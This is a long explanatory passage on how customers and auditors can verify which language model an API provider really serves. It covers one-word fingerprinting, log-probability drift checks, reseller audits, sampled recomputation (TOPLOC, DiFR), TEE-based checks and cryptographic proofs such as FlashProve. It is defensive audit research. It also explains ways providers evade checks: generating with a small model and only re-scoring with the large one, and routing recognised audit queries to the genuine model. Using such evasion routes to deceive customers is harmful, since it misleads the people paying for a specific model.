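*One Token Is Enough*, a July 2026 study by Tomáš Bruckner, needs only one-word answers. Its ten requests are for a random number from 1 to 100, another from 1 to 10, a random letter, word, colour, animal and city, a coin flip, a favourite number and a favourite colour. Each comes in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 prompts.

Bruckner sent prompts to 165 models on OpenRouter, usually 30 times each at temperature 1. Including some extra runs at temperature 0, the study collected 326,047 answers and cost $34.44. The models' answers showed strong and distinctive patterns. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o mostly answered 42, 37 or 57. Claude Sonnet 5's answers concentrated on 47 and Llama 3.3's on 53, while Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time.

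To check a service, the auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, the auditor computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of answers, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The service passes if the average divergence is below a threshold. A looser threshold causes fewer false alarms but more misses, so Bruckner reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates match. The trials compared two halves of the same model's answers in 165 genuine cases and halves from different models in 27,060 impostor cases.

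| Prompts used | Queries, at 15 per prompt | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

An error rate of 7.3% is low enough for choosing which services to investigate, but too high for accusing a service of substituting another model. If 100 of 1,000 services did so, the test would flag about 93 of them and about 66 of the 900 that did not, so roughly two flags in five would be wrong.

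Real audits will also do worse than these trials, because the reference copy and the service usually run on different hardware and software. In the split-half trials, a random impostor scored further from the reference than a random genuine case 97% of the time. When the reference answers came from a different provider, the figure fell to 88%. The method needs the model's immediate one-word reply, so it can't handle models that always reason before they answer, such as OpenAI's o-series, and Bruckner left them out.

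Writer, an AI company, markets palmyra-x5 as its own proprietary model, but the fingerprints showed a distance of only 0.141 between its answers and those of Qwen3-235B, an open model. The median distance between two halves of a single model's answers was 0.140. Bruckner presents this as a fact about the answers and makes no claim about Writer's intent.

### Estimating how much of the traffic is genuine

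Zhang, Zhang and Qin also use random numbers and strings, and they estimate what fraction of requests a gateway sends to a substitute. They train a classifier to pick out replies that are unusual for the advertised model. If the reference produces such replies at a rate a, the substitute at a rate q and the service at a rate f, the estimated fraction is

ε = (f − a) / (q − a).

If a = 2%, q = 50% and f = 12%, for example, about 21% of requests went to the substitute. An auditor who doesn't know what the substitute is can set q to its maximum, 100%, which gives a lower limit of about 10% for that share. When 30% of requests went to a substitute, the method detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. This average covers only pairs of models whose random answers differed enough for the method to work.

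*API-TAIL* needed a few hundred queries to detect substitution on 10% of requests. It also met its false-alarm target on all 26 plain honest services it tested. The queries for an audit cost cents, but the auditor needs the open weights and a few minutes on a GPU to score the replies.

### Watching for changes over time

An auditor can use a service's earlier answers as the reference instead of a copy of the weights. Comparing them with new answers shows whether the service has changed, regardless of which model it served at first.

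Log-probabilities make this very cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent services the single letter "x", asked for one token in return, and recorded the log-probabilities of the top candidates for that token. These numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged several readings for each candidate and computed

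S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are candidate i's average log-probability before and after, and n is the number of candidates. A permutation test shows whether S is larger than the normal variation would produce.

The researchers tried this method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. The method gave a higher S to an altered model than to an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. The comparable figure was 87.8% for multiple-choice algebra questions and 67.0% for Gao, Liang and Guestrin's MMD test. Hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the MMD test. The benchmark consists largely of small changes, some as small as one step of further training, so it doesn't show how the three methods compare when a provider swaps in an entirely different model.

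Frequent checks need a strict threshold. An auditor who tests one service every hour for a year runs 8,760 tests and should expect about 440 false alarms at a threshold of 0.05. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues therefore reported a change only when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They followed 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models and none in OpenAI's 19 services.

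The causes remained mostly unknown. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one service at Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, so the change was probably superficial.

The method's main weakness is that it needs log-probabilities. Of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints the researchers could reach, only 164 returned them. Providers can also make the checks more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter.

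Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need log-probabilities. They look for prompts where two first tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely, so that a service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other even at temperature 0. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the service then returns only one of them. If both tokens are equally likely, three answers to a single prompt will all agree a quarter of the time by chance, so the method averages over five prompts. They found such prompts for 78% of the 131 services they searched. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year for a typical service.

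Eight of 53 services changed during 23 days of daily monitoring. In one case, Together AI's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. A customer who kept using the old name and never read the changelog would not have known.

### Audits of open models

In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin audited 31 services, covering four Llama models at nine companies. An honest provider might run Meta's weights at either 32 or 16 bits, so a service failed only if its answers differed from those of both versions. The researchers lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%, repeated each test on ten samples and failed a service only if at least half of the repeats failed. Each audit cost at most 93 cents.

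Eleven services failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. Some deviations were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and its answers appeared less varied. Every service from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together and states that no audited company saw the results before publication.

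Two years later, Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that served the same model and found 10 pairs that were further apart than the 5th percentile of distances between different models. The paper describes these pairs as differing more than two distinct models typically do. This overstates the result, because 95% of pairs of different models are also further apart than that cut-off.

An honest service can also fail a test. In *KBF* (2026), Fang, Feng and colleagues ran Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test on honest services under six combinations of role instructions, temperature and added documents. It raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials, compared with only 1 of 16 when the settings matched. The alarms correctly detected a different distribution of answers, since telling a service to act as a financial compliance officer changes that distribution, but they were wrong as evidence that someone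 had swapped the model.

### When the weights are secret

Nobody outside their developers has a reference copy of GPT-5 or Claude, but an auditor can use a developer's own API as the reference and test companies that resell access to it.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, investigated shadow APIs, its term for unofficial resellers that give access to models in countries where the developers don't sell them. The researchers identified 17 such resellers used in 187 academic papers, and audited eight models at each of three. They used a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and matches the replies to the closest known model. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two models sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

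Four of the 11 don't look like cost-cutting, because the match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 for GPT-5-mini, which would save a reseller nothing. On services that the researchers set up themselves, the tool gave false alarms in 3% of trials and missed 5% of substitutions, compared with 4.67% and 18.67% for Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test.

The same audit shows that a service can pass verification tests and still perform much worse than the official API. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model, and the MMD test found no difference in their answers to competition mathematics problems. But they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for Google's own API.

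Lin and colleagues asked ten gateways 55 questions, five times each, and trained a classifier to recognise each model from its replies. The classifier recognised 97% of replies from OpenAI's own GPT-5 as GPT-5. Across the gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. They also compared bills with published prices and found that one gateway had overcharged by 62.8% for GPT-4o.

Fang and colleagues designed their own test to tolerate legitimate differences in settings. The auditor asks a reference model for obscure numerical facts and keeps the questions it answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong. Another model is unlikely to repeat all the same mistakes. The auditor then counts how often a service's answers differ from the recorded ones and checks whether the count is higher than the reference model's inconsistency can explain. Among 16 models, the test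 detected all 155 substitutions with a model in the same or a lower price tier and raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. Once the questions are ready, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents.

At six resellers, 7 of 28 services failed. Six of the seven sold Claude models, and two of the seven were close to the threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 contradicted its own recorded answers 4.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for one reseller's version. Seven resellers offered Opus at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version failed at five of them and the more expensive version at one, a difference that is hard to explain by random faults.

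| Source | What it tested | Compared with | Failed or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Equality Testing* | 31 Llama services | Meta's weights | 11 (35%) |
| *One Token Is Enough* | 34 pairs of providers of the same model | each other | 10 (29%) |
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | 24 services at 3 unofficial resellers | known models | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 services at 6 resellers | official services | 7 (25%) |
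| Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues | 189 services, over 4 months | their own earlier answers | 29 (15%) |
| Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues | 53 services, 23 days | their own earlier answers | 8 (15%) |

These percentages don't measure how many providers cheat, because the audits chose services in different ways and counted different things as failures, and a change over time may be a legitimate update. But deviations are common enough that customers have good reason to check. The audits may also miss some deliberate substitution, because a provider that recognises an audit can send its questions to the genuine model.

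Every comparison also depends on a trustworthy reference, because an error in the reference would make honest resellers look dishonest. Fang and colleagues used Amazon's service as the reference for Claude Opus 4.6, but Amazon was one of the two companies with the most failures in the 2024 Llama audit.

The developer's own service is the hardest to test. Outsiders can monitor it for changes, or compare it with an authorised copy elsewhere, as Bruckner did with GPT-4 on Azure and at OpenAI. They may be able to test some narrower properties without a reference. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes such an audit of how much reasoning effort a service applies.

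Customers can also rerun public benchmarks and compare the results with the developer's published scores, but a weaker model can match a stronger one on some benchmarks. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, which one reseller appeared to be serving as GPT-4o-mini, scored 42.93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%, but only 3.33% on competition mathematics, where the real model scored 14.44%.

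Stronger evidence about a closed model requires the developer's help. Zhang, Sun and colleagues propose hiding a mark in reasoning summaries, but this works only if an auditor gets access to the model beforehand and the provider agrees to add the mark. Even then, the mark identifies the model that wrote the summary, which may not be the one that wrote the answer.

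## The case for rechecking a sample of the provider's work

Attestation requires special chips, and outside tests need many answers because they can only compare overall patterns. Some researchers favour rechecking a sample of the provider's work, which can be done on ordinary hardware but needs the provider's help. The provider keeps a small trace of each computation, and a checker who has the model's weights reruns some of the requests and compares the results with the traces. If the provider ran the model as advertised, the two match except for rounding errors. The checker might be a customer, an auditor or another company, and usually needs to read the requests it reruns.

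### Why checking costs less than answering

To generate text, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token. A checker already has the finished answer, so it can run the prompt and answer through the model together and get the scores for every position in a single pass. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) report in *TOPLOC* that this can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) give a more cautious estimate in *DiFR* of 3 to 5 times faster.

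Starting from the finished answer also avoids the worst effect of nondeterminism, in which a near-tie between two tokens changes the rest of the text. The checker evaluates each token given the provider's earlier tokens, even where it would have picked differently, so a mismatch at one token doesn't invalidate the comparison at the next.

### Compact traces of a computation

A model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces its scores. Activations are better evidence than text because a different model produces different activations even when it picks the same token. But they also take up far more space. For Llama-3.1-8B, the activations of the last layer alone take up 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens.

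TOPLOC, a method from the company Prime Intellect, reduces this to 258 bytes. It keeps only the 128 largest activations for every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. When two almost equal numbers cancel, the result may be exactly zero on one GPU and a small remainder on another. To avoid storing the positions separately, the software finds the polynomial of degree 127 that passes through all 128 (position, value) points and stores its coefficients at two bytes each.

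The checker recomputes the activations, finds the 128 largest, and evaluates the provider's polynomial at their positions. It then compares the exponents (order of magnitude) and mantissas (digits) of each pair of numbers. At 16-bit precision, the check fails if more than 90 exponents differ or if the average mantissa difference exceeds 10 on a scale of 0 to 127. In honest runs across different GPUs and software, at most 28 exponents differed and the average mantissa difference never exceeded 6.3.

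Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on four models with 2,000 prompts. It accepted every answer from the right model and rejected every answer from a wrong one. It also rejected every answer produced with a hidden system prompt, such as an instruction to always praise tacos. These changes are large, but the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was small, and the researchers expect that a checker might need the same hardware and software as the provider to tell the two apart reliably.

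A provider can also evade TOPLOC by generating the answer with a small model, then running the finished text through the large model once and recording the large model's activations. The trace will pass because it shows only that the large model processed the text, not that it generated it. The provider still saves money, since a single pass costs less than generating the answer with the large model.

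### Sampling with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues closed this loophole with Token-DiFR, which uses the answer itself as the trace. Serving software chooses tokens using pseudorandom numbers, which look random but are determined by a starting number called the seed. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they get the same numbers.

Most modern serving software samples with a method called the Gumbel-Max trick. For each token i, it takes the model's score ℓᵢ, draws a random number gᵢ from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and computes

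zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ,

where T is the temperature. The token with the highest total wins. Over many seeds, each token wins as often as the model's probabilities require, but for any one seed there is only one winner. An honest provider and a checker will therefore disagree only when rounding reverses a near-tie. In the paper's tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

When they do disagree, the size of the gap is informative. Let t* be the provider's token and t̂ the one that the checker would have picked. The score for that position is

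δ = z(t̂) − z(t*),

which is zero if the tokens match. Suppose the checker's totals are 5.30 for "river", 5.28 for "stream" and 3.10 for "lake". If the provider returned "stream", δ is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned "lake", δ is 2.20, which is much harder to explain. The checker caps very large values so that one freak token can't dominate, averages δ over many tokens, and compares the result with the averages from known honest runs.

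The real scores separate in the same way. In an honest run of Llama-3.1-8B, 99.9% of tokens scored 0.12 or less. When the weights were quantized to 4 bits, one token in a hundred scored above 1.04. Most tokens still matched, because a quantized model usually produces the same token as the original, so a single token proves little.

A checker without the seed can measure how improbable the provider's tokens are on average. But a provider can adjust the temperature of a quantized model until that average matches the expected value. On Llama-3.1-8B, this adjustment made the seedless check little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantization.

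### What DiFR detects

The paper also describes Activation-DiFR, which compares activations instead of tokens. The provider and the checker both multiply the last layer's activations, a list a of several thousand numbers, by the same random matrix P. This compresses the list to a fingerprint of perhaps 8 numbers. The checker then computes the distance

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖,

where â is its own list. Random projections of this kind approximately preserve distances, so two lists that were far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart. The comparison gives evidence even when the tokens match, and it doesn't need a shared sampling seed. To reach the same accuracy, Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. Like TOPLOC, though, it can't show which model chose the words, and the provider has to modify its software to save the fingerprints.

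The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens at temperature 1. The honest runs used 16-bit weights on NVIDIA A100 and H200 GPUs, with one or four GPUs per run. Each altered run changed one setting.

The paper reports its results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered batch of tokens gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest batch. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. A test with a high AUC can still miss many altered batches at a strict threshold, so the paper also reports a version that covers only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The table shows both for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

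| Method | Change | Tokens | AUC | AUC with false alarms below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | wrong seed | 100 | 0.9999 | 0.9976 |
| Token-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.9768 |
| Token-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Token-DiFR | 8-bit cache of earlier tokens | 1,000 | 0.9786 | 0.7177 |
| Token-DiFR | 8-bit cache of earlier tokens | 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
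| Token-DiFR | temperature 1.1 | 10,000 | 0.7688 | 0.4975 |
| Activation-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.9854 |
| Activation-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 4 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

An AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens is a strong result, since the MMD test in *Model Equality Testing* used up to 12,500 tokens from each side, although that test covered a wider range of changes. However, 300 tokens are not quite enough when false alarms must be rare. Token-DiFR also could not reliably detect the small change in temperature even with 10,000 tokens, but it detected the change within a few thousand when the checker used the same GPUs and software as the provider.

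The results also depend on which runs count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with the correct 16-bit weights on a second serving program, from Hugging Face. Excluding tokens that the checker's settings ruled out, the average score for these runs was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit weights. The researchers left these runs out of their main results because the differences were too large to treat as noise. A provider that used this program in good faith could therefore look as bad as one that had quantized the model.

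Other researchers want to get rid of the tolerance. *EigenAI* (2026) describes serving software that produces identical bits on every run, so a recheck only has to test whether the outputs are equal. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) leaves the provider's software unchanged and predicts its rounding errors. This method reproduced exact outputs from four types of NVIDIA GPU. The checker would have to know the size of each batch, and *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the details of a provider's hardware and software are often not fully known.

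At temperature 0 the random term disappears, so anyone with the weights can use Token-DiFR without a seed from the provider. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were consistent with the nearly 16-bit precision it advertised, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with its advertised 8 bits. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A clean result at temperature 0 has limited value, because a provider could serve the right model at that setting and a different one at others.

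Checking ordinary traffic would require providers to let customers set the seed and to disclose how they sample. vLLM, a popular open source serving program, already supports both. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, a common technique that speeds up a large model by having a small one draft tokens for it to accept or reject. A provider that uses it would have to record how each token was chosen.

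### How many requests to recheck

Nobody has to recheck everything. If a provider cheats on a fraction f of its requests, a random request is honest with probability 1 − f, and n random requests are all honest with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A checker who never makes mistakes therefore catches at least one cheated request with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of requests cheated | Requests checked | Chance of catching at least one |
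|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

If a provider serves a fraction f of requests with the wrong model, a random sample of about 3/f requests has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For f = 5%, that is 60 requests, whether the service handles ten thousand requests or a billion.

Cheating less often delays detection but doesn't increase what a provider can expect to save before it is caught. Suppose a provider serves a million requests a day, saves a tenth of a cent each time it cheats, and faces 60 random checks a day. About one request in 16,700 is checked, so on average the provider can cheat about 16,700 times before it is caught, saving about $17, whether that takes a few hours or several weeks. Any penalty much larger than that, such as losing a customer, makes cheating unprofitable. Ong and colleagues propose such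 a scheme, in which providers earn rewards for valid batches of answers and pay penalties for invalid ones. The provider must not know which requests the checker will choose until it has handed over the answers and their traces.

Real checks sometimes flag honest requests, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of checks. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest requests, an honest provider has a 45% chance of being flagged at least once in 60 checks. A checker therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate or a rule that requires several flags before accusing a provider.

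Random checks provide much less evidence about any particular answer. If 3,000 checks find no cheating, the checker can be 95% confident that the provider cheats on less than about 0.1% of requests. On a service with a million requests a day, the provider could still be cheating on nearly 1,000 a day, and the checks don't show which ones. The cheating may also be concentrated on particular customers. If a provider altered answers only for one law firm that sends one request in 100,000, the 3,000 checks would have about a 3% chance of including any of that firm's requests.

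The firm could ask for a recheck of one important answer if the provider had kept the trace. Activation-DiFR suits this because it needs only a few tokens. Token-DiFR may need thousands of tokens to detect a subtle change, more than most answers contain, so it often verifies a batch as a whole rather than each answer.

### Checking without a GPU or without the weights

The methods described so far require the checker to have the weights and a GPU to run them. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that customers of a closed model never have the weights. Two proposals from February 2026 each remove one of these requirements.

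*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) removes the checker's need for a GPU. The provider first makes a cryptographic commitment to the activations of every layer, a short string that fixes the numbers without revealing them. The checker chooses which entries to see only after the provider has committed. The provider then reveals those entries and proves that they match the commitment, and the checker recomputes them from the weights, which an ordinary processor can handle.

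In the paper's tests on LLaMA2-13B, the method detected 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. Many of the attacks were designed to leave the last layer almost unchanged, which put TOPLOC at a disadvantage because it checks only that layer. On the attacks from TOPLOC's own paper, the two methods performed about equally well.

If only some layers are checked, the provider can cheat in the others. Baser and colleagues give priority to layers that strongly affect the output, but a provider that knew they always checked those could alter the rest without risk, so they also choose some at random. When all the checked layers were chosen at random, about 20% of attacks by such a provider went undetected, and about 11% of attacks both went undetected and changed the output. When the checked layers were always those that strongly affect the output, 4% did both.

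*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) describes an audit that lets the developer keep its weights secret. The provider first publishes a hash of the full-precision model. With each answer, it sends the customer a commitment to the model's scores. An auditor posing as an ordinary customer sends requests and demands an audit after receiving the answers. The provider then reruns the audited requests at full precision inside a TEE, using the same tokens. The TEE outputs only how far the original scores were from the full-precision ones. The paper says the method works without trusted hardware, but its prototype uses an Intel TDX processor for this step. A cryptographic proof could replace the TEE, but would require much more computation.

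Over many tokens, the distances differ clearly. For a 70-billion-weight Llama model, honest 16-bit serving produced a large distance at 0.017% of tokens, compared with 1.7% for 8-bit weights and 11% when the researchers substituted a model with 8 billion weights. But the test must almost never flag an honest provider, so it uses a very strict threshold for each request. At that threshold, it detected a substituted model on 42% to 99% of requests and 8-bit computation on only 1.3% to 10.3%.

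Repeated audits make up for this weakness. If a check catches a request on which the provider cheated with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ. With f = 10% and d = 1%, fd is 0.1%, so the auditor again needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance. Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 audits a day and failing the provider only if more than three requests fail. Even if the test caught only one audited request in 1,000, a cheating provider would fail on at least 30% of days and have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of passing every day for a month. An honest provider would fail on less than one day in ten million, but this estimate depends on a false-alarm rate that the researchers extrapolated from at most a few thousand requests.

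| | Baser and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's cost on every request | 0.1 seconds after a 10-second answer | 0.3% to 1% less throughput |
| Cost of one check | 12 milliseconds for the checker | 400 to 900 times as long as answering, for the provider |
| What the checker needs | the weights and the prompt, but no GPU | a published hash, and requests that look ordinary |
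| What remains unproved | layers it did not choose, and errors within the tolerance | rare cheating, and almost anything about a single answer |

The 3,000 daily audits would take as long as answering 1.2 to 2.7 million requests. That is a small burden for a service with billions of requests a day but a heavy one for a service with a million. The commitments to activations require a one-time setup with secret numbers, and if those numbers leak, the provider may be able to fake its proofs.

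### A trusted processor that checks the GPU

Some designs combine recomputation with the trusted hardware used for attestation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), for example, proposes that customers rerun selected parts of a proprietary model's computation inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and check that the results match within a tolerance.

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriAttn, a system that checks every request instead of only a sample. It runs on a server with an Intel TDX processor and an ordinary GPU. The GPU does most of the heavy computation, and the processor's TEE checks the results before using them. The customer has to trust the TEE but not the GPU, so the provider doesn't need a GPU with a confidential mode.

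This is practical because checking a matrix multiplication is much easier than doing one. If the GPU says that the product of A and B is C, the TEE picks a secret random list of numbers w and tests whether

A(Bw) ≈ Cw.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the usual way takes about n³ steps, while this test takes a small multiple of n². A wrong C will almost certainly fail unless the error is within the tolerance for rounding. VeriAttn applies this test to attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention also requires exponentials, which the test can't check. For those, the TEE raises the GPU's results to powers, multiplies them together, and checks that the logarithm of the product equals the sum of the inputs weighted by those powers.

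On a model with 14 billion weights, these checks were 11 to 20 times faster than redoing the work in the TEE. The researchers corrupted the GPU's results in 1,000 trials of each check, and VeriAttn detected every corruption, with no false alarms in 1,000 clean trials. But each corrupted number was off by at least 0.01, and the trials did not include a GPU that deliberately kept its errors within the tolerance.

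For 6,000-token prompts, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than an older way of dividing the work between a TEE and a GPU. The main comparisons are with other verified systems, so they don't show how much slower VeriAttn is than an unprotected GPU. VeriAttn would give the law firm evidence about the computation behind its own answer, without relying on random checks of other people's answers. But the GPU works on unencrypted data, so the machine's operator could still read the contract in the firm's prompt.

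## The case for cryptographic proof

Attestation requires users to trust a chip maker, and rechecking requires them to trust a checker who has the weights and usually reads the requests. Some cryptographers want to remove the need to trust either. In their approach, the provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights once, then sends each answer with a mathematical proof that those weights produce that answer from the prompt. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on one such system, argues that this is the only kind of evidence that rests on cryptographic assumptions alone.

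The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proofs. In November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype that greatly reduced this, to roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary serving for a model with 400 billion weights.

### Proving one multiplication

Matrix multiplication takes up most of a language model's running time, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. Suppose a model computes one entry from the activations (2, 5) and the weights (3, 4). The correct result is 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26. A customer who can't see the weights wants to verify it.

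The provider first commits to the weights by publishing a short fingerprint that it can't later match to different weights. The fingerprint resembles the Merkle root that Tinfoil uses, but it also lets the provider reveal a value and prove that it was calculated from the committed weights.

The next step is the sumcheck protocol, which most provers for large models use, according to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. It turns each pair of numbers into a straight line. The activations become a(X) = 2 + 3X, which is 2 at X = 0 and 5 at X = 1, and the weights become b(X) = 3 + X. The provider sends the product of the two lines:

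g(X) = a(X) b(X) = 6 + 11X + 3X².

The customer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26, then picks a random number, say 10. The provider reveals that b(10) = 13 and proves that this fits the commitment. The customer works out a(10) = 32 and checks that g(10) = 416 = 32 × 13.

To claim that the result was 27, the provider would have needed a different polynomial, such as 6 + 12X + 3X². At X = 10 this gives 426 instead of 416, so the check would fail. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so if the customer picks X from N numbers, a false claim passes with probability at most 2/N. Sable picks from about 2¹²⁴ numbers, so the chance is less than one in 10³⁷. Soundness is the property that a false statement almost never passes.

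A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds of this kind, because each round halves the number of terms. A full proof links such checks through every layer of the model. For exponentials and other functions that are hard to express as sums, the provider proves that each input and its output appear together in a fixed table. The provider gets the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it can write the whole proof alone but can't choose convenient numbers.

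The value b(10) = 13 also tells the customer something about the weights, and with a second value, such as b(20) = 23, the customer could work out both weights. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by masking the values with random numbers, so the customer learns only that the statement is true. Sable lacks this protection. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and recommends the current version for open models and auditors.

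### The first systems

Proving a computation takes far longer than doing it. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips are fast at arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to about 256 bits. The provider also has to account for every intermediate value. To prove 4,096 tokens on a model with 32 billion weights, Sable needs about 108 billion table lookups.

zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight Llama model over 2,048 tokens. A year later, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, proved a pass of GPT-2, a much smaller model, in less than 25 seconds. That was up to 279 times faster than the earlier systems they compared it with. But a model needs a new pass for each token it writes, so proving one pass doesn't cover a whole answer.

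*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) extended proofs to whole answers. Like the recomputation methods, the system starts from the finished text and certifies that it is correct, which avoids proving each step of the generation. It proved about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small Gemma 3 model, and verification took 1 to 3.7 seconds. Dividing the work among several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. In August 2026, the startup Attestable announced a speed of 53 tokens a second (3,180 a minute) for a 31-billion-weight model, although the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

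### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve on November 2, 2026. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. FlashProve's computation grows with the number of weights used per token rather than the total. It also loads the weights a few layers at a time, so it can run on one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

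Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives these figures from the project's performance guide:

- One H100 with 24 processor cores proves 111 tokens a second when it handles 24 requests together, and 17 a second when it handles one.
- The proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 megabytes. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.
- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Each customer downloads about 6.5 megabytes once per commitment.

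Proving a batch of 24 requests takes almost four minutes, and proving a single request takes about one minute, so the proof arrives well after the answer. The masking that hides the weights limits the number of requests. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that before FlashProve, only one other system had produced a proof for Maverick, and it took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster per token, not adjusting for hardware.

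| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | A100 GPU | 2.6 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | processors only | 2.9 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | processors only | 1.4 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | H100 GPU | 53 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 41 to 65 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (17 billion per token) | H100 GPU | 111 |

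Solberg also adjusts for model size. FlashProve takes about 1/54 as long as zkLLM per token and per weight used, partly because it runs on a newer GPU.

### How much of the answer it covers

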